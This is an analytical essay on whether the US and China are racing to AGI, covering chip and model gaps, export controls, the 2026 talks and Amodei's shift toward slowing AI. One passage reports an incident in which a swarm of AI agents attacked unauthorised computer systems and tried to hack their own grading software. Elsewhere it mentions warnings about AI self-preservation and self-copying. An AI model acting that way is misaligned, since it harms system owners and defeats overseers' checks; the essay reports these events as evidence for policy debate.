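Transformer also points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but much weaker evidence against a race, because the US government hasn't pooled America's computing power either, and American companies are plainly racing.

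Rendall and colleagues don't yet see secrecy or technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race, though China could have a secret programme. Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. A government that expected its lead in AI to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to allow that, but giving models away is also a sensible way for a company in second place to win customers.

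### What Chinese companies want and can afford

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. So China is racing to AGI in the sense that some Chinese companies are trying to build it.

Chinese developers have less money than their American rivals. Transformer compares Zhipu, which had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a start-up against the most famous investment in the industry and leaves out giants like Alibaba, which can pay for AI from their other businesses. But American companies do spend on a much larger scale. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes them spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Alexandr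 Wang, then the head of Scale AI, once told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Whatever that figure included, private investment is now far larger in the United States.

Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. The usual view in Silicon Valley is that language models will become AGI if companies train them with enough computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, think a true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

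It is hard to tell how much of this is choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. The laboratories may sincerely prefer other approaches, but these limits explain their behaviour well, so it is weak evidence of what they would do with more chips.

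### Chinese warnings about AI

Chinese scientists and officials have publicly worried about the same AI disasters as their American counterparts. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI set off an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In 2020 Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, warned that AI systems might harm people to protect themselves. In 2023 China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged risks from "unintended issues of control".

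In an official document from 2024, the body that writes China's cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same document requires companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. The Chinese government evidently worries about losing control of AI, but its instructions on censorship are much more specific.

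Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views are, and it ends in 2024. In December 2026, Thorbecke argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. But fear of AI doesn't rule out racing to build it. Amodei and Altman have both warned of catastrophe while running leading AI companies, and a Chinese executive could do the same.

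### The gap between models

By autumn 2026 most headlines said that China was catching up. In September the Associated Press story *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported that Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were rapidly closing the American lead. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had measured a performance gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the change came after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks by itself. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

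Percentages like these make the two countries look closer than they are. Suppose every leading model correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions on a test. The best American model also answers the ten hard ones, and the best Chinese model answers four of them. Their scores are 100 and 94, a gap of 6%, but the American model has answered two and a half times as many hard questions.

Percentages from different tests also can't be read as a single trend. Abiri's article of August 2025 cited a gap of 2%, well below Bloomberg Intelligence's average for the following year. The two figures probably came from tests of different difficulty, not from China falling that far back and then recovering.

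Months are a better unit, because they show how long a lead would last if its holder stopped. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. In late November, after Washington and the American laboratories had taken new measures against Chinese developers, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. So the United States does lead in models, but only by months, less than the two years in Amodei's hypothetical example. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and either country may have better ones that it hasn't released.

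### The gap in chips

China is much further behind in hardware. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, set out the figures in autumn 2025 in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He compared the published plans of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI chip in 2025 | Slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100, which was three years old | About four times as powerful as an H100 |
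| Chips made in 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000, though some estimates run to millions | About 5 million |
| Best AI chip planned for 2027 | About as good as an H100 | About 26 times as powerful as Huawei's |
| Chips expected in 2027 | Would need about 200 million to match Nvidia | 7 to 8 million |

The last row follows from the others. If Nvidia makes 7.5 million chips and each does the work of 26 Huawei chips, Huawei must make about 195 million to supply the same computing power. McGuire calculated that this would take 11 million silicon wafers a year, on fairly generous assumptions about the share of Huawei's chips that work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses about 17 million a year for all its customers.

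McGuire assumed for simplicity that both companies make only their best chips, which exaggerates the gap if Nvidia still sells many older ones. He also compared the companies' output, not each country's supply. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese companies have smuggled its chips or rented them abroad. Scott Alexander cited projections of what each country would add in 2026, and these give a lower but still large ratio.

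McGuire wants to keep the controls he helped write, so he has a reason to say they are working. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has the opposite interest and has said that China is "nanoseconds behind". By then Washington was willing to let American companies sell China chips slightly better than China's own. McGuire noticed that this policy gives those companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are. His numbers come mostly from Huawei's own plans, which makes them more credible than Huang's remark.

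### Whether export controls widened the gap

Huawei's history is the best evidence that export controls can work. In 2019 it designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, judging by specifications, and TSMC made it. The US government then cut Huawei off from TSMC. According to McGuire, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Chinese factories seem stuck at 7-nanometre chipmaking, an older generation, because they can't buy the machines needed to make more advanced chips.

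That break came from the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei, more than two years before the controls of October 2022. The later controls probably helped keep Chinese factories from recovering. Nvidia's chips would also have improved quickly whatever the US government did, and this accounts for much of the growing gap.

Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Asia Times (2026) found this to be the consensus among Chinese commentators before the September summit. Huawei reportedly planned to double its output to 600,000 AI chips in 2026, as we would expect if the controls had sent it customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia. But demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere, and Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers but left them with worse chipmaking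 tools, and so far the effect on tools seems to have mattered more.

The gap in chips has therefore grown while the gap in models has shrunk, partly because scarcity made Chinese developers use chips more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts their lean approach with that of American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance. Chinese developers have also got around the shortage by learning from American models and renting American chips abroad.

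### Distillation and rented chips

In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a stronger one. Companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

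If the official is right, the gap in months understates the American advantage. A lab that distills a stronger lab's models can nearly match them, but it will struggle to overtake them and will do worse if the stronger lab blocks distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have now started trying to block it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

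The US restricted the second workaround the same month. The 2022 controls stopped China from buying the best chips, but its companies could still use them in other countries' data centres. For example, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences where overseas data centres would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

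People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that losing this access entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Suppose each new Moonshot model arrives six months behind the best American one, then falls another month behind every month until Moonshot replaces it. The lag would average 9 months if Moonshot released a model every six months (ranging from 6 to 12), and 12 months if it released one every year (ranging from 6 to 18). Doubling the interval would therefore add about three months to the average lag, or more if each new model also arrived further behind.

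It is too early to know whether this will happen. Unnamed people made the forecasts within weeks of the rule taking effect, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier restrictions. Z.ai has already responded with GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers who are suddenly losing tactics they had long relied on. If they do fall behind, supporters of export controls can argue that earlier controls disappointed because they had too many gaps.

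### What people could have known in 2019, 2022 and 2025

Someone who took up the race framing could only use the evidence of the time, and it changed a good deal.

| Year | China's aims | China's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A public goal of leading in AI by 2030, with industrial targets | Huawei had designed a chip that could rival Nvidia's best, but depended on Taiwan to make it |
| 2022 | No public evidence of a state AGI project, but a policy of merging civilian and military technology | Huawei had lost its manufacturer and was making no AI chips |
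| 2025 | Company heads talking about AGI, but a national plan that didn't mention it | DeepSeek had come within months of OpenAI, while Huawei's own plans showed its chips falling further behind |

In 2019 and 2022 a well-informed person could reasonably see China as America's main rival in AI and want to keep advanced chips from its military, but there was no public evidence that China was racing to AGI. By 2025 the case that it was racing was stronger, because DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could follow American companies closely and its founder wanted AGI, though the evidence about the Chinese state had hardly changed.

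Supporters of the race framing can reply that China's abilities matter more than its aims. Beijing could change its mind quickly, while the United States would need years to rebuild a lead it had given up, so a prudent government plans for what a rival could do. This is a good argument for keeping a lead as insurance, but a weaker one for speeding up, because it doesn't depend on China racing now.

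Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in the other direction, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). That fits the public record on Beijing's plans, but it fits less well with the ambitions of China's own AI executives. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

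### Whether race talk fulfils itself

Because of the security dilemma, China could also start racing because Americans say it already is. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't obviously racing now but may feel compelled to if people come to believe that it is.

One Chinese reaction to American policy came from the participant who told Samm Sacks's conference in Shanghai that the AI Action Plan made it harder to argue for guardrails. Another came in 2026, when a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) took the warning as Beijing's signal of its biggest concern. Asia Times found state media and commentators saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected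 further American curbs to make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

These reactions show suspicion and a wish for independence, but none of them shows China starting a race to AGI. They respond mostly to what Washington did, such as restricting chips, and only a little to the word "race", so dropping the word while keeping the controls might change less than critics of the rhetoric hope. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, asks whether the two powers can compete without "domination or permanent confrontation". Because state media write partly for foreign readers, the article may reflect Chinese policy or just be good publicity for it.

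The most interesting evidence that American policy pushed China to race would be the new phrase about AGI in the Five-Year Plan, which came eight months after the AI Action Plan declared a race for global dominance. But only the timing links the two, and DeepSeek's success would explain the phrase equally well. The claim would be much stronger if Beijing began to pool computing power, stopped its companies from publishing their models, and gave American policy as the reason.

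Talk of a race has had a clearer effect in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, though within months he was negotiating with China about AI.

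### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) published a commentary calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years, according to Thorbecke. They resumed before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

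During the visit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

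The White House announced that the US and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same agreement in *Urgent* (2026) but used the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge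 of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The talks count against the view that China won't discuss AI risks with the United States, and suggest that export controls don't make such talks impossible. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting even though the rule on overseas data centres took effect that week, and with the Washington meeting even though the accusations about distillation came about two weeks before Xi flew there.

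They are much weaker evidence that the two countries could agree to slow down. Nothing announced so far limits what either country may build or lets either check that the other is holding back. An incident channel requires far less of them, since both governments would want to know quickly whether an AI agent attacking their banks had escaped from a laboratory or was acting on orders.

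## Whether views followed evidence or employment

Nobody can look inside a person's head to see why they favour an American lead, but what they did, and when, can rule some explanations out. Four questions help:

- Did the person hold the view before taking the job?
- Did the view change when the evidence about China, or about the dangers of AI, changed?
- Did the person break with an employer, a customer or the government when doing so was expensive?
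- Do people in similar jobs disagree with one another?

A job can't have produced a view that someone already held. Chhabra, Buchanan and McGuire, for example, all favoured chip controls before they joined the White House, so working there didn't convert them. A captured person, whose job has shaped their beliefs, holds those beliefs sincerely and may make sacrifices for them. A sacrifice is therefore good evidence against cynicism but weaker evidence against capture.

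### Helen Toner and her colleagues

Spending years in Washington does not reliably lead people concerned about AI safety to believe in a US–China race. Helen Toner, for example, helped found CSET in 2019 and was running it in September 2025, when she told the podcast host Robert Wiblin, "I don't think it's that clear that we're racing with China towards AGI."

Toner accepted that the two countries compete, but she objected to calling it a race, because a race has a finish line and whoever crosses it second gets nothing. That description would fit if the first AI able to improve itself pulled further ahead with each generation. But AI may spread gradually through many uses, in which case a country slightly behind would lose little. She thought it "pretty risky" to treat the winner-take-all version as obvious, because that makes some hard trade-offs look easy.

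Her reasons included evidence about China. She saw little sign that Chinese leaders expected AGI soon, and she put Chinese models about nine months behind, perhaps more. She also criticized the export controls, which her own think tank had influenced, saying there was very little agreement on what they were for. She attributed this partly to "China bad" being one of the few things people in Washington could agree on. A measure that hurt China could win support without anyone having to explain how they would know if it was working.

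CSET had gone against Washington opinion before. When it opened, the common view was that skilled immigrants helped the economy but were purely a risk to national security, because they might leak or steal information. In some of its earliest research, CSET studied how these immigrants also made the country more secure.

Toner did not adopt the race framing despite more than six years at a national security think tank. She is only one person, though, and as the think tank's head she can disagree with the prevailing view more safely than a new analyst can. The interview also appeared on the EA Forum, where scepticism about arms races is common, so expressing doubts there was not especially risky.

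Chhabra, Toner's former CSET colleague, told ChinaTalk the same month that the United States should not try to make this a close race. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to a Senate committee for Anthropic that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. He had worked on that administration's China policy, but he risked little by criticising it with Trump in office. His disagreement with Toner is better evidence that views did not simply follow employment. CSET can't have imposed a single view on its staff if two of its best-known alumni and leaders disagreed this much.

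### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Amodei already supported an American lead in AI. Amodei (2025) had called for "proactive development efforts and strong export controls" in the Wall Street Journal six months earlier, and he had testified to the Senate before that. The contract therefore didn't create his view, although a company can seek a customer's business long before signing a deal.

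The two sides soon fell out over how the Pentagon could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that wording.

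The Department of War threatened to drop Anthropic from government contracts and label it a supply chain risk. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* says officials might also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to get around Claude's safeguards. Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) begins by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

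Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the company promised to fight the decision in court but told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

Because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Anthropic disagreed and was considering seeking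 further review.

All this counts against the idea that Amodei talks about China to please the government. A company that only wanted to please the Pentagon would have signed. Amodei also kept making the China argument for months after the administration blacklisted his company, when it was unlikely to win him much favour there, though Congress was still listening.

But Amodei refused two particular uses of AI while endorsing the larger aim of defeating autocracies with it, so the dispute was not about China. Someone who had absorbed that aim from national security colleagues could have refused the same uses. Refusing may also have helped Anthropic hire. In November Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

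Anthropic has lost revenue more directly because of its views on China. Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve any business in the world with a majority Chinese owner, and that no other leading AI developer did this. But the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to distill Claude, so it is hard to say how much of a sacrifice the policy is.

### What Amodei changed his mind about in 2026

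Amodei said a good deal about both China and the pace of AI in 2026, and only one of his positions moved much.

| Month | On the pace of AI | On China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Open to slowing a little if Chinese companies agreed | Likened selling China AI chips to giving North Korea nuclear weapons |
| June | Compulsory testing, with government power to block dangerous models | Democracies should form a coalition and deny chips to their adversaries |
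| September | Developers must slow down | Slow by no more than the American lead, sell China no advanced chips, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments |
| November | Legal limits on using AI to improve AI, and a delay to Anthropic's next model | Authoritarian states must not build AI first, so keep export controls while seeking coordination on safety |

The January remarks come from the World Economic Forum in Davos. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also open to slowing down if Chinese companies did the same, and that he estimated they were about six months behind.

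Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also renewed his 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on AI risks and defend one another. Evidently still thinking about his argument with the Pentagon, he also proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stopping the government from buying bulk data about Americans.

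He thanked several people for comments on drafts, including Jason Matheny of RAND and Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, so his contacts with Washington's security think tanks continued after the break with the Pentagon. That isn't evidence that they shaped the essay, since his plan for a coalition was already well over a year old.

Three months later Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and had tried to hack the software that graded their performance. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds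 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's change of position is the best evidence that his views respond to facts. In February 2025 he told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce better evidence of danger, and he changed his position when such evidence appeared. He also explained that he hadn't wanted to slow down in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria.

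Other things had changed by September too. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the government to prepare to pace AI research through international coordination. Shultz (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had published widely read warnings that AI was speeding up dangerously. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race between companies and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in front has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everyone. Amodei may have been responding to the evidence, his own staff and his company's position at the same time.

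Amodei's view of China barely changed. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", and the September essay endorsed Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his argument, in which he expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies work to avoid. He adds that if China kept control of its AI anyway, it could use it to dominate democracies militarily.

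Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control everywhere except in the passage on China, where he treats it as an obedient weapon. That is a little unfair, because the passage mentions both dangers. The claim about careful American companies is a bigger problem, because the incident that helped persuade Amodei to slow down happened at an American company, and he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He could reply that Chinese developers would be worse, but his own evidence should have made him less confident of the difference.

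Few facts about China could change his mind, because he worries about what the Chinese government could do with powerful AI, whether or not it is trying to build AGI now. A Chinese government plan that doesn't mention AGI wouldn't ease that worry. He may be right, but we can infer little about whether he would follow the evidence from the fact that he hasn't softened his view.

### The training delay

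In arguing for a lead, Amodei says that the leader should use it to work on safety, and in November 2026 Anthropic did some of that. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to align the model better and to protect it from theft, and no incident had prompted the delay.

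*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

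The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 1% of the American lead, though the group suspects its model slightly underestimates this. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

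A less noticeable measure could provide more time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

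The delay fits more than one explanation. Someone who had always wanted a lead for the sake of safety would use it to delay. Someone who mainly wanted to beat China would approve of at least the better protection against theft, since it also keeps Chinese spies out. A company about to sell shares might also like to look responsible, though investors may be less pleased to wait for the product.

The AI Futures Project shares many of Amodei's worries but reaches a different conclusion. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the project would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while also slowing China down.

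The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. If the project is right, a lead of 6 to 12 months isn't much use for safety. Even on Amodei's figures, the lead covers only part of the time he wants, which gives him a reason to seek both tighter export controls and an agreement with China.

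Amodei's job gives him a strong reason to be optimistic about this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that he "has to take this position", because Anthropic's strategy can be justified only by the belief that good practice and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. The AI Futures Project, which became known for forecasting fast and dangerous progress, has a reputation to protect. But the two sides can say which fact they disagree about, which we would not expect if employment alone explained their views.

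Mowshowitz doesn't work at Anthropic or run an AI company, and he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He still agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports the three chip control bills that Amodei backs.

### Who supported talking to China

People who want a lead in order to gain time should welcome talks with China, because an agreement could give them more of it. Those who have absorbed a hostile view of China from their colleagues might see the talks as a sign of weakness.

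On 12 September, Amodei proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments, which was not what the president wanted to hear. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Trump rejected pacing AI as a gift to China and then called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Altman and Elon Musk had both endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication, but Grech found that neither had defended it since Trump's attack. Grech was writing only three days later, so their silence may not mean much. In November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the incident channel with China.

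Amodei's offer of cooperation came with a demand that Washington sell China no advanced chips, which may have given Beijing little reason to accept it even if it was sincere. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

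Bessent's position also changed, at least in emphasis. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By October he accepted that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). He also said the United States would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). The summer's incidents may have persuaded him, but by then Trump had agreed to the dialogue, and a Treasury secretary who opposed it would have been contradicting the president. Bessent's job therefore explains the change at least as well as the evidence does.

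Some Washington think tanks wanted the talks to go further. IFP, which promotes scientific and technological progress, recommended ways to maintain American leadership in AI and also proposed using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and begin talking about how to moderate the speed of AI development. It expected no treaty but thought it would be foolish not to try. Habryka had suggested in 2024 that seeming friendly to China was a serious disadvantage in Washington, but by 2026 these organisations evidently thought they could recommend talks despite this.

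Opposing talks with China wouldn't prove capture either, because a diplomat could reasonably expect little from them given past dealings. Toner told Wiblin that American diplomats have reasons to doubt China as a negotiating partner. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and the consensus is that the theft resumed within months. The United States sent some of its best AI policy people to official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, while China sent specialists in handling Americans.

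### What a survey could add

Toner, Amodei and Bessent are all prominent, which makes them poor evidence about everyone else. The head of a company or think tank is freer to disagree in public than a junior analyst. We would most expect to find capture among junior analysts who slowly adopted the views of their office, but they would leave no essay or court case behind. Even the prominent cases rest on public statements, so we would not see a private change of mind in either direction.

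A survey could cover more people and promise them anonymity. The employees' letter of July 2026 has more than 1,300 signatures, but it can't replace a survey because the signatories chose themselves, and we can't infer from it what colleagues who didn't sign believe. It also covers only people at AI companies, not safety researchers in government. The letter does suggest that working for a company in the race doesn't stop people from wanting to slow the race down, and it came two months before Amodei's essay.

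A better study would ask the same questions of safety researchers in government, security think tanks, companies and universities. It would ask separately how far behind China is, how likely loss of control is, and whether the United States should speed up. If people in different jobs agreed about the first two and disagreed about the third, their employers or values would be a more likely cause of the disagreement than the evidence.

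If 65% of safety researchers in government wanted the United States to speed up, compared with 50% of those outside, a survey would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. It might be hard to find that many safety researchers in government. Asking the same people before and after they changed jobs would probably require fewer, and it would help to separate capture from selection, which a single survey can't do.
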